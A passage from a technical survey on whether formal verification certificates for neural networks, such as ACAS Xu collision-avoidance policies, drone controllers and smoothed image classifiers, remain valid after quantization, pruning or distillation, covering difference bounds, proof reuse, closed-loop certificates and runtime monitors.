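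The weakness at larger distances probably has the same cause as the bad bound for x and 0.9x. Debbas and colleagues pass zonotopes through the two networks separately and subtract them only at the end. In a very small region neither network's output varies much, so this loosens the bound only slightly, but in a larger region the outputs vary far more than rounding changes them. They also tried letting the two zonotopes share their input unknowns, but the average width hardly changed. Each network's uncertain ReLUs still add their own unknowns, which can't cancel.

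None of these average widths would be narrow enough to carry over an ACAS Xu certificate. Paulsen and colleagues give the range of the scores as −0.5 to 0.5, so no advisory can lead another by more than 1. If Debbas and colleagues used the same scale, even an interval 1.4 wide is wider than the entire range. QEBVerif's integer program could tighten its bounds further but would take much longer, and the comparison leaves it out. The plain zonotopes are some 300 times faster than QEBVerif's first stage, at about two milliseconds per query, so an engineer could use them to screen many bit widths before trying to prove anything about the best one.

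### Networks of different shape

Pruning whole neurons makes it harder to pair the neurons of the two networks, because a layer with 50 neurons in the original may have only 40 in the pruned network. *SimCert* (2026) solves this by putting a dummy neuron that outputs zero in place of each removed neuron, so every neuron has a partner again. The dummies don't affect the pruned network's outputs. The difference between a removed neuron and its dummy is the original neuron's value. When the toy policy loses its second neuron, the original's throttle is higher than the pruned network's by 0.4h₂, which gives the correct range of 0 to 0.2.

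The paper overstates the novelty of this by presenting it as something earlier programs couldn't do. Paulsen and Wang had already pointed out that removing a neuron can be represented by setting all its incoming weights to zero, and Teuber and colleagues pad narrower layers with zeros.

*SimCert*'s larger departure is to certify that the outputs of the two networks differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of the input region, measured by volume. This share does not come from sampling, although the paper calls γ a "confidence level". The program computes two linear functions of the input that bound the true difference from below and above. It then treats the inputs as independent random numbers, spread evenly over their ranges, and bounds the probability that either function goes past the limit.

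An older method, PROVEN, used Hoeffding's inequality for this last step, taking into account only the range of each input. *SimCert* uses Bernstein's inequality, which also takes the variance into account and gives a tighter bound when the difference between the networks varies little. The paper gives an example with one input x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, where the difference lies between the linear functions 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the networks agree to within 0.5 on at least 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's raises that to 23.6%.

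Both figures are far too low. The upper function never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one stays above −0.5 whenever x is greater than about −0.56, so the networks agree on at least 77.8% of inputs. General inequalities are useful because this direct calculation is much harder with hundreds of input variables, but the example shows how loose they can be.

### Is agreement on most inputs enough?

The paper argues for certifying that the bound holds on a share of inputs, because a bound that must hold on every input fails if there is a single bad one, however rare. An engineer may then discard a very efficient network over a negligible risk. Designers of such systems usually promise that the systems work with high probability, not that they never fail. A failed strict proof also doesn't show how often the compressed network deviates too far. One network might do so on 0.5% of inputs and another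 on 10%, and both would fail.

The last argument is a good one for choosing between candidate networks, but a share of the input region has serious problems as a basis for a safety claim. It measures volume, and a device in use doesn't draw its inputs evenly from the region. The 0.01% where the networks disagree might contain the encounters that matter most, or the ones an attacker would pick.

Small shares also add up when a policy acts repeatedly. The paper suggests a level of 99.99% for aviation. A controller that decides once a second makes 3,600 decisions an hour. If each had an independent 0.01% chance of falling where the networks disagree, the chance of at least one such decision in an hour would be about 30%. Real decisions aren't independent, since one state leads to the next, so the actual number of disagreements could be lower or higher. An aircraft might never enter the part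 of the region where the networks disagree, or it might stay there for many steps. A disagreement may also be harmless, but the certificate doesn't show whether it is.

In *SimCert*'s own experiment, the relaxed guarantee gained fairly little over the strict one. *SimCert* compares a CIFAR-10 classifier with pruned versions of it and looks for the largest change to 30 randomly chosen pixels at which the outputs still agree to within ε. The strict results came from NeuroDiff.

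| Neurons or weights pruned | ε | Largest change, all inputs | Largest change, 99.99% of inputs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.500 | 9% |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.372 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.350 | 17% |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.439 | 19% |

An engineer who can accept a region 8 to 17% smaller in each direction gets a guarantee with no exceptions. A property such as φ₃ has to hold throughout a fixed region, so the engineer can neither shrink the region nor leave out an unknown part of it.

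The linear functions let the device recognize the exceptions, which makes them easier to accept. In the one-input example, the proof covers every x above about −0.56. A device could check that condition before each decision and switch to a cautious fallback, such as braking, when x is outside that range. The two functions then give a strict guarantee on a known set of inputs, and the share of the region they cover determines only how often the device has to fall back.

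## Can an old proof be reused on the new network?

When no difference bound is small enough to carry a certificate over, the verifier has to prove the property again for the derived network, but the old proof can save time. Much of a verifier's work is finding a way to divide the problem into parts it can prove, and a division that worked for the original network often works for one with slightly different weights. The verifier can start from that saved division, or from saved bounds on the neurons' values at a middle layer. It still checks the derived network itself, so an old proof that fits badly wastes time but can't produce a false certificate.

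### A proof as a tree of cases

Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. They first bound the network's output over the whole input region. If the bound neither proves the property nor leads to a counterexample, they split the problem in two and bound each part. A split can divide the range of an input or separate the cases where a neuron is on from those where it is off. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every part or found a counterexample, and the splits form a tree.

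In the first section, proving that the toy policy's throttle never falls below 0.1 took four pieces. Suppose a verifier finds them by cutting the range at 0.5, then cutting the left part at 0.3, then cutting what remains on the left at 0.2. The table lists every range it has to bound. The last column gives the same bounds for a derived network whose weights we have rounded to eighths:

y = 0.625 · max(0, 1.25x − 0.203) + 0.375 · max(0, 0.5 − x)

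| Range of x | Lower bound, original | Lower bound, derived |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.080 | 0.075 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.112 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.106 | 0.104 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.260 | 0.263 |

A verifier that starts from scratch on the derived network makes all seven calculations, and the first three fail again. If it starts with the last four ranges, it makes only four calculations. Those ranges cover everything from 0 to 1, so the proof is complete. If the calculation had failed for one of them, the verifier would have split that range further.

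*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a verifier that reuses the tree in this way and also removes splits that achieved little. IVAN scores each split by how much it raised the lower bound on each of its two parts, taking the smaller of the two increases. The cut at 0.5 scores 0, because the bound on the left half stayed at 0. The cut at 0.3 scores 0.08 and the cut at 0.2 scores 0.026. If IVAN drops the cut at 0.5 and keeps the other two, three ranges remain: 0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.3, and 0.3 to 1. The derived network's lower bound on the last range is 0.107, so three calculations now prove the property. If more splits are necessary, IVAN favours the kinds of split that helped most in the original proof.

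Reuse alone avoids just under half of the calculations, because a tree with n final parts contains only n − 1 failed attempts to skip. Pruning can save more: in the best case Ugare and colleagues report, on an MNIST classifier with 16-bit weights, it cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28, and the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

IVAN was tested on networks with weights quantized to 16-bit and 8-bit integers. The table shows how many times faster it was than the same kind of verifier starting from scratch, over all the queries that the from-scratch verifier could settle.

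| Networks | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, three convolutional networks | 1.9 to 3.2 | 1.3 to 1.8 |

Coarser rounding moves the weights further, so the old tree fits the new network less well. To see where the method stops working, Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight in the five image classifiers. With changes of 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times faster than starting from scratch. With changes of 10%, it was slower on four of the five networks, and on one it took almost twice as long. IVAN is also slightly slower on some easy queries, where the tree is so small that reusing it saves little time.

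One theorem in the paper guarantees that the old tree will be enough, but only when compression changes nothing except the last layer. The total change in that layer's weights, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, must be at most

(smallest proved margin) / (size of the property's coefficients × largest size of the values entering the last layer)

The old certificate would remain valid after a change this small under the transfer rule, even without running the verifier. Quantization and pruning usually change every layer, and the evidence on whether a certificate remains valid after those changes is experimental.

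In 2025, G. Zhang, Z. Zhang and others published an incremental verifier that first checks the parts of the problem most likely to contain a counterexample, a likelihood they call "counterexample potentiality". This order makes sense when compression may have broken the property, because the verifier can stop at the first counterexample. If the property still holds, the verifier has to prove every part anyway, so the order matters much less.

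### Reusing bounds from a middle layer

A verifier can also save a set of safe values at a middle layer. In the toy policy, if h₁ is between 0 and 1 and h₂ is between 0 and 0.1, the throttle is at most 0.65 + 0.04 = 0.69, within the limit of 0.7. This bound depends only on h₁ and h₂, so any set of inputs that keeps them within these ranges is safe, and the verifier can skip the rest of the network.

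Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, call such a box a template. Their program, FANC, transfers templates from an original network to its quantized or pruned versions. The steps for the toy policy rounded to eighths are as follows.

1. FANC adjusts the box. The derived network's first neuron can reach 1.047, so the upper end for h₁ has to rise, say to 1.05.
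2. It checks that the new box is safe in the derived network. The throttle there is at most 0.625 × 1.05 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.694, so it is.
3. It runs each range of inputs as far as the middle layer. For x from 0.4 to 1, h₁ lies between 0.296 and 1.047 and h₂ between 0 and 0.1. Both fit in the box, which proves the limit for this range.
4. If a range doesn't fit, FANC continues the ordinary proof to the output. For x from 0 to 0.4, h₂ can reach 0.5, which is outside the box. The full calculation bounds the throttle at 0.373, so the limit holds here too.

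In a real network, the amount of widening the box needs isn't known in advance, so FANC runs the derived network once on the unaltered image and extends the box to include a small neighbourhood of the resulting values. This is a guess, but the second step rejects any box that has become unsafe. Because of the fallback, FANC proves at least as many properties as DeepZ, the incomplete verifier it is built on.

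Checking a template takes time, so a template saves time overall only if many queries can use it. Ugare and colleagues therefore chose attacks that produce hundreds of queries per image. For example, an attacker who can repaint any one 2-by-2-pixel square in an MNIST image has 729 squares to choose from, and each is a separate query. The original networks were four robustly trained classifiers with 1,400 to 8,960 neurons.

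FANC was up to 4.1 times faster than DeepZ on networks with 16-bit floating-point, 16-bit integer or 8-bit integer weights, with a median speedup of 1.55 times. On networks with 10 to 90% of their weights pruned, it was up to 2.8 times faster, with a median of 1.48. These figures exclude the time taken to create the templates. For verifying both the original network and one quantized version, the total speedup ranged from none to 2.35 times.

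The speed-up can disappear abruptly. On a fully connected MNIST network, FANC was 2.8 times faster than DeepZ with 60% of the weights removed, 1.1 times faster with 70% removed, and slightly slower with 80% removed. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with 8-bit weights, only 28% of the templates were still safe, and the speed-up was at most 1.14. As a quick test beforehand, Ugare and colleagues suggest feeding both networks some sample inputs and recording the largest relative difference between their values at any layer. In the pruned MNIST network, this difference was 10% at the highest pruning rate where FANC worked well and 16% at the lowest rate where it didn't.

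FANC also gives no overall speed-up for the most common robustness property, in which every pixel may change slightly. This property needs only one query per image, so the time spent creating the templates can't be spread over several queries. In the quantization tests, the networks converted their integer weights back to floating point before calculating, so the certificates cover the rounded weights but not the rounding that an integer-only chip applies to the neurons' values.

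### How often one template fits many queries

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) measures when templates help. It shares proofs between different queries about one image on one network, not between an original network and a derived one. The results still matter for compression because FANC also needs a few templates to cover many queries, and must apply them to a network that has changed.

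Their cost model explains why the savings are modest. If a network has L layers that each take equally long, a template at layer k saves (L − k)/L of the work on each query that matches it. With seven layers, a template at the third and 80% of queries matching, the saving is 0.8 × 4/7, or 46%. Verification is then at most 1.8 times faster, before counting the time spent creating and checking templates. A template at an earlier layer would save more on each matching query, but fewer queries would match.

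Queries fail to match a template largely because of undecided neurons, which might be on or off. A neuron that is undecided in one query must also be undecided in any template that covers that query. If each query has different undecided neurons, a template that covers several queries has so many of them that its bounds are too loose to prove anything.

How often this happens depends strongly on how the network was trained. Das and colleagues ran 750,000 queries about attacks that change a few pixels on each of twelve networks. Templates at fixed layers, as in earlier work, made verification up to 1.9 times faster on networks trained to resist patch attacks. On networks where few queries matched, templates slowed verification by as much as 14%. No queries matched on the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training.

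The program FastCert first runs 200 trial queries per image, then selects which layers should have templates, if any. It was 1.13 times faster on average than the fixed scheme. Where templates were useless, it cut the average slowdown from 10.1% to 1.6%. An engineer with a newly compressed network could run the same kind of trial before relying on templates from the original network.

### Reusing votes

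Randomized smoothing, which certifies a majority vote over noisy copies of an input, has neither a tree nor a template to save, but it does have a vote count. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, reuse this count for a quantized or pruned network. Let p be a lower bound on the original's share of votes for the winning class, and let ζ be an upper bound on how often the two networks disagree on a noisy copy. In the worst case, every disagreement takes a vote away from the winner. The derived network therefore gives it at least p − ζ of the votes, and the certified radius is

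σ · Φ⁻¹(p − ζ)

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If p = 0.90 and ζ = 0.01, the radius falls from 1.28σ to 1.23σ. The two bounds each have a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the confidence falls from 99.9% to 99.8%.

This saves time because a rare event takes fewer samples to measure precisely. Estimating a share to within half a percentage point at 99% confidence takes 216,900 samples if the true share is 50%, but only 41,500 if it is 5%. After 8-bit quantization or 10% pruning, the average ζ was 1% or less on the networks Ugare and colleagues measured. They also reuse the original noise, so they already have the original network's vote on each copy and only have to run the derived network. When p is very close to 1, measuring ζ has no advantage, and the method goes back to counting the derived network's votes.

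On a 110-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with 8-bit weights, the method took 0.71 hours to reach the same average radius that ordinary smoothing reached in 2.91 hours. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it took 22.5 hours instead of 27.8. The table shows the method's speed-up on pruned networks, averaged over three noise levels. The speed-up was larger at higher noise levels.

| Weights removed | CIFAR-10, two networks | ImageNet |
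|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.30 to 2.70 | 1.19 to 1.87 |
| 10% | 1.24 to 2.25 | 1.04 to 1.54 |
| 20% | 0.99 to 1.63 | 0.87 to 1.01 |

At 20% pruning on ImageNet, the two networks' outputs differ so often that ordinary smoothing is usually faster. Ordinary smoothing also gives larger radii when the engineer can run the derived network on more than about 70% as many noisy copies of each input as were used for the original. Subtracting ζ can only shrink the original's radius, so this calculation wouldn't show any robustness gained from compression.

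### What a distilled student can reuse

FANC's templates are ranges for particular neurons, and IVAN's trees for image classifiers consist of splits on particular neurons, so both programs require the two networks to have the same architecture. A student with a different number of neurons has no counterpart for most of those ranges and splits. As with difference bounds, sharing the teacher's architecture doesn't help a student trained from fresh weights.

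Cuts in the input range don't involve neurons, so a verifier could try a teacher's cuts on any student with the same inputs, but they may not suit the student. For example, a single interval pass proves both limits of the toy policy's one-neuron student without any cuts. Starting from the teacher's pruned tree would take three passes to prove the lower limit.

The smoothing method is the exception, because its theorem requires only that the two networks usually agree on noisy copies of the input. Ugare and colleagues tested it on quantized and pruned networks, but the calculation would also be valid for a student of any architecture. But a student may disagree with its teacher far more often than a quantized network disagrees with its original. If the disagreement rate ζ is 0.10, a teacher's vote share of 0.90 guarantees the student only 0.80, and the radius falls from 1.28σ to 0.84σ. If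 the teacher's share is 0.60 or less, the student has no guaranteed radius.

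## Do guarantees about a whole control loop survive compression?

A guarantee such as "the aircraft never collide" depends on a sequence of actions, each of which changes the network's next input. Whether it survives compression depends on the error in each action and on how the system dampens or magnifies that error.

### How an error grows around the loop

Suppose the original and derived controllers start in the same state, and their actions in any one state never differ by more than τ. Let b be the most that the next state can shift per unit of change in the action. Let a be the most that one step under the original controller can multiply the distance between two states. The distance d between the two paths then satisfies

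d after the next step ≤ a · d + b · τ

Suppose b · τ = 0.01. If a is 0.9, the system pulls neighbouring paths together, and they never drift more than 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1 apart. If a is 1.1, the bound on the gap grows to 11.6 after 50 steps. The same compression error is therefore harmless in the first system but possibly disastrous in the second. Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025) point out in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* that standard theorems bound the gap between paths in terms of the controller's error, and that these bounds are stronger for systems that pull paths together.

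This calculation fails for a policy that picks its action from a list, because a tiny change in the state can then change the action completely. For example, two aircraft in nearly the same state may receive opposite advisories, one to turn strongly left at 3 degrees per second and the other to turn strongly right at the same rate. If neither advisory changes, their headings differ by 60 degrees after ten seconds, and no finite a covers that jump.

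The timing of an error also matters. *DyQ-VLA* (2026) studies vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In one test, the robot recovered from an offset added to its action at one step but failed when the same offset was added at a different step.

### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

One way to prove a closed-loop property is to bound the states the system could reach after one step, then two, and so on. Marzari and colleagues note that these bounds get looser as the number of steps grows. The usual alternative is to find a function of the state that proves the property for any number of steps.

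A barrier certificate is such a function for safety. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, define it as a function B that meets three conditions:

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x
B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x
B(next state) ≤ λ · B(x) for every state x that is not unsafe, with λ between 0 and 1

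The system starts with B at or below zero. The third condition keeps B there, since λ times a number at or below zero is also at or below zero. Every unsafe state has B above zero, so the system never reaches one.

A Lyapunov certificate proves that the system settles at a target, such as a drone returning to its hovering point. It is a function V that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, rather like a measure of energy. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, require that, for every state with V(x) below a threshold ρ,

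V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x)

where κ is positive. The next state must also stay within the region that the verifier examined. With κ = 0.5, V at least halves at every step.

Both certificates turn a property of infinite trajectories into a one-step condition that a verifier can check for a whole region of states. The next state depends on the controller's action, so compressing the controller can make the condition false.

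A control barrier function requires only that, in every state of a chosen safe set, at least one permitted action satisfies the barrier condition. This doesn't depend on which action the policy picks, so compressing the policy can't invalidate the function. But the function keeps the system safe only if the device chooses a suitable action, for instance by using a safety filter to correct the policy's choice. If the function is itself a neural network, compressing that network means it needs a new proof. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this proof as the bottleneck that limits how large the network can be.

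### How much controller error a certificate tolerates

Suppose V changes by at most K per unit of change in the state. An action error of τ shifts the next state by at most b · τ, so it raises V there by at most c = K · b · τ. For the derived controller,

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x) + c

V still falls whenever V(x) is above c / κ, so the derived controller brings the system towards the region where V is at most c / κ and keeps it there once it is inside. The system also stays in the original region, where V is below ρ, as long as c is at most κρ and the shifted states remain within the region that the verifier examined.

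Take a drone that has drifted a distance x from its hovering point. Without correction, the drift grows by 20% per step. The controller applies u = −0.7x, which two ReLU neurons can compute:

next x = 1.2x + u = 0.5x

With V = |x|, this loop has a Lyapunov certificate with κ = 0.5. If a chip rounds u to the nearest multiple of 0.25, the error is at most 0.125. Since K and b are both 1, the drone should end up within 0.125 / 0.5 = 0.25 of its target. The table shows the loop with and without rounding, starting from x = 1.

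| Step | Original x | Action on the chip | x with the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.118 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.141 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.169 |
| 7 | 0.008 | −0.25 | 0.203 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0 | −0.006 |

The original drone converges to the target, while the other one repeatedly drifts away and gets pushed back. From step 3 to step 4 its distance rises from 0.098 to 0.118, which violates the Lyapunov condition. A verifier checking the old condition for the chip would correctly find a counterexample, even though the drone never strays far. The engineer should instead try to prove the weaker property that V falls everywhere outside a small region around the target and that the drone can't leave that region once inside.

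Clamping is more dangerous than rounding here because its error isn't limited to a small amount. If the chip can't output a correction larger than 0.25, a drone that starts at 1.5 moves to 1.8 − 0.25 = 1.55, then to 1.61, and never comes back.

A barrier certificate tolerates errors in a similar way. The derived controller satisfies B(next state) ≤ λ · B(x) + c, so B can rise above zero but not above c / (1 − λ). The system stays safe if B exceeds that limit on every unsafe state. With λ = 0.9 and c = 0.01, the limit is 0.1, but with λ = 1 there is no limit, since B could rise by 0.01 at every step. Whoever certifies the original controller can prepare for compression by choosing a λ below 1 and proving that B exceeds some stated positive value on all unsafe states.

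Mestres and colleagues started with a controller that solves an optimization problem at every step to find an action that is safe and moves the system towards its target. To save time, they trained a network to imitate it. In simulation, they used both to steer a point around three round obstacles. The original controller converged to the target. The network avoided the obstacles from every starting point they tried, but converged only to a small region around the target. They also tested a version of the network whose last layer forces every action to satisfy the safety and stability inequalities, and it converged to the target. If the device computes the correction accurately, a layer like this could also protect a compressed network, because it corrects whatever action the earlier layers produce.

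*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) starts with a controller designed to keep a system stable despite disturbances up to a known size. An integer program then computes the largest difference between this controller's actions and those of the network that replaces it. If that difference is no larger than the disturbance the original tolerates, the network also keeps the system stable. The paper also offers a second test, which checks stability conditions for the network directly and in practice proves more networks stable.

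For pruning, the formula in *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* could give τ before any weights are removed. The paper bounds only the error in a single action and leaves safety over whole paths to future work. Its formula multiplies the sizes of the layers, so τ may far exceed the certificate's tolerance.

Some controllers contain an internal loop. A monotone operator equilibrium network computes its output by repeating a calculation until it converges, and a single margin in the network's weights guarantees convergence. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (Li, Leong and Chaffey, 2026) derives a check on whether rounding the weights eliminates this margin. On MNIST, networks rounded after training to three or four bits diverged, while those with five or more converged, as the check predicted. Training with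 rounding restored guaranteed convergence at four bits. The guarantee covers only the calculation inside the network, so the system the network controls would still need its own certificate.

### Compressed controllers in simulation

Controllers can keep their average performance with very few bits. In *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) trained controllers with rounding for five simulated walking and running tasks. They counted a quantized controller as a match if its average reward was within one standard deviation of the 32-bit average. Two or three bits for the weights and internal values were enough for a match on every task.

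The inputs often needed more precision than the network's internal values. The controller selected for a hopping leg used 2 bits internally but 6 for its inputs, and the one selected for another task used 3 and 8. Kresse and Lampert attribute this to the first layer, because the network can't distinguish two similar states once rounding has merged them. When they added noise to the inputs, the quantized controllers did at least as well as the 32-bit ones.

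These are averages over 1,000 runs per trained controller, and one crash in 1,000 runs would barely change them. The controllers also had no certificates that rounding could invalidate, because Kresse and Lampert trained them with rounding from the start.

Larger robot policies show the feedback more directly. *ActQuant* (2026) compresses a vision-language-action model to about 2.5 bits per weight. It measures the error by letting the compressed policy control a simulated robot and computing what the 16-bit original would have done in each state visited. This comparison is the relevant one for τ because τ has to hold in the states that the derived controller reaches. At the lowest bit widths, performance fell first on the longer tasks, where errors have more steps to accumulate.

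The choice of which errors to allow also made a large difference. At the same bit width, a rule based on how much each weight affects the robot's actions gave a success rate of 88.4%, compared with 57.7% for a rule that ignored the actions.

*Quantizing in the Loop* (2026) explains how tests on recorded data can miss the problem. A quantizer chooses its rounding to keep the error small on sample inputs. If one input feature is always zero in those samples, the quantizer can round that feature's weight very badly without increasing the error on them. Once the 2-bit policy controls the robot, its small errors lead to states where the feature isn't zero and the bad weight causes larger errors. Choosing the rounding based on states that the policy itself had visited, instead of on demonstrations, reduced the error in 427 of 432 layers.

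### Collisions in ACAS Xu

In the best-known attempt to prove a closed-loop property of a compressed policy, Bak and Tran set out to show that the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks never let two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same altitude. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed, all of which favour the system.

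Following every possible encounter forwards would take far too long, so they worked backwards from the collisions.

1. They divided all collision states into small pieces, according to the positions, headings and speeds of the aircraft and the last advisory.
2. For each piece, they computed exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid and ran the networks on each grid point, keeping only the states in which the networks really issue the advisory in question.
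4. They repeated this from the states that remained. If none remain, no path leads to that collision. If the aircraft are ever more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, the search has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

The first attempt used a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 pieces. It usually found a collision in less than a minute. Rounding the state could have caused these collisions, so Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

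In one case, a fast intruder comes into range and the system orders a turn immediately, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path, causing a collision. In a third case, which lasts 159 seconds, the measured bearing of the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees a few seconds before the collision. Both values represent the same direction, but the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

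Safety could be proved only for restricted speeds. One proof covered an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It used a finer grid, checked 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. Another fixed the speeds at 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder, and took about a minute. When the aircraft flew at 950 to 1,000 feet per second, collisions reappeared, including one at 964.1 feet per second that was confirmed without rounding.

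Both safety proofs apply to a system that rounds its state before running the networks, so an aircraft would need that rounding built in for the proofs to cover it. Both also check the separation only once a second, so two aircraft approaching at 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. The collisions that Bak and Tran found don't depend on either simplification.

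Random testing would probably have missed most of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters for aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 batches of the same size for aircraft whose altitudes were converging.

| Encounters | Collisions per 1.5 million | Fastest own speed in a simulated collision | Own speed in a collision found by backward search |
|---|---|---|---|
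| Same altitude | 17.07 | 452.3 ft/s | 881.6 ft/s |
| Converging altitudes | 0.07 | 343.0 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

That is about one collision in 88,000 encounters at the same altitude and one in 21 million with converging altitudes. A batch of 1.5 million encounters with converging altitudes would usually contain no collisions.

The compressed system is unsafe, but the collisions can't be attributed to compression alone, despite the paper's title. Bak and Tran report no matching search on the original lookup table, which might lead to the same collisions. The slow aircraft's inability to escape looks like a limit of the system's range, which they suggest extending. The turn back into the intruder's path could come from the table's logic or from the network's imperfect copy of it. The experiment also doesn't test what happens when an engineer stores the weights with fewer bits, because its "quantization"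 rounds the aircraft's state before the networks run and leaves their weights unchanged.

The missing comparison looks feasible, because the search only runs the policy and doesn't analyze the network's layers. The same search could run on the table or on versions of the networks with 8-bit weights. It builds on an idea from *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021), which rounded the inputs of the ACAS Xu networks and checked single decisions by trying every rounded input. Jia and Rinard note that floating-point errors can't invalidate the result if the target device itself computes the outputs. For a system with few inputs, repeating the closed-loop proof after compression may therefore be simpler than transferring the old one.

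### Repairing a certificate after deployment

Lv and colleagues repair a barrier certificate, without starting again, when a new obstacle appears after deployment. The obstacle adds unsafe states that the old certificate didn't account for. Their method draws a box around the obstacle and keeps the old policy and certificate outside the box. Inside the box, it tries three repairs, starting with the one that needs the least computation.

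The method first keeps the policy and recalculates only the last layer of the certificate's network by solving a linear program. If that fails, it adjusts the policy as well. As a last resort, it retrains both the policy and the certificate's network inside the box. Finally, it checks the steps on which the system enters or leaves the box, because the system could be safe inside and outside the box but unsafe when crossing between them.

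They added five obstacles to each of four small simulated systems, and the method restored the guarantee every time. Retraining everything from scratch failed in most cases within the two-hour limit. Where retraining succeeded, the repair was 17.3 times faster on average. After all five repairs, the policies' average reward was 16.2% lower than the original's.

This method does not handle compression. A repair may change the policy inside the box, but the method assumes the policy outside is still the one the old certificate covers. Quantization and pruning usually change the policy's actions throughout the state space, so no region is left where the old certificate is known to hold.

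An engineer could try treating the whole state space as the box and recalculating the certificate's last layer for the compressed policy. Lv and colleagues did not test this, and it would scale badly because their linear program checks the conditions at grid points, with an added margin to cover the states in between. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10,000 points in two dimensions and a trillion in six.

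For some controllers, a new proof is practical. Shi and colleagues trained controllers for a simulated drone to be easy to verify. Verification took 49 seconds when the controller received the drone's exact state and 0.8 hours when it had to estimate the state from measurements. The best earlier method took 1.1 and 8.9 hours, and its guarantees covered much smaller regions. These times are for the uncompressed networks, and a quantized version could take longer.

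### Checking a certificate while the system runs

An engineer who can't re-prove the certificate for every state can have the device check it only for the states it could soon reach. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that does this. At each step, the monitor computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a set time, then checks the certificate there. If the check fails, it triggers a fail-safe, such as a backup controller.

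The monitor requires only a model of the system and limits on the actions, such as the maximum thrust, and not the policy's weights. An engineer could therefore compress the policy and keep the same monitor, as long as the compressed policy stays within the same limits.

The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another, with a control step every 0.1 seconds. It took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average when predicting up to 20 seconds ahead. For one certificate, a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, an ordinary verifier had failed to determine within two hours whether it was valid, while the monitor found violations during the runs.

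How often the monitor warns depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. For another faulty certificate, it raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Looking further ahead gives more warning, but it also covers more states that the satellite may never reach, so some of these alarms could be unnecessary.

The monitor's guarantee requires every check to finish within one control step, and an average of 16 milliseconds doesn't prove that. Checks take longest near the edge of the certified region, where the monitor has the most pieces of the network to examine and the fail-safe has the least time to act. A compressed policy that settles in a wider region around its target, as the toy drone's did, may spend more time near that edge.

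Violations found in this way can also help improve the controller. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) monitors a policy together with its certificate and uses the violations to repair both. The certificate's conditions can fail well before the system reaches an unsafe state, so monitoring them gives an earlier warning than watching for accidents. An engineer could collect these violations for a compressed controller in simulation before deployment. A repaired controller that passes all its runs would still need a proof covering the states those runs never reached.

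## What does approval of a large model say about a small one derived from it?

Every certificate discussed so far covers a network small enough for a verifier to analyze. Large language models are far too big for that, so developers and outside evaluators approve them through tests. Those tests cover only the original model, and no proved margin or difference bound extends their results to a quantized or distilled version.

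### The largest networks that verifiers can handle

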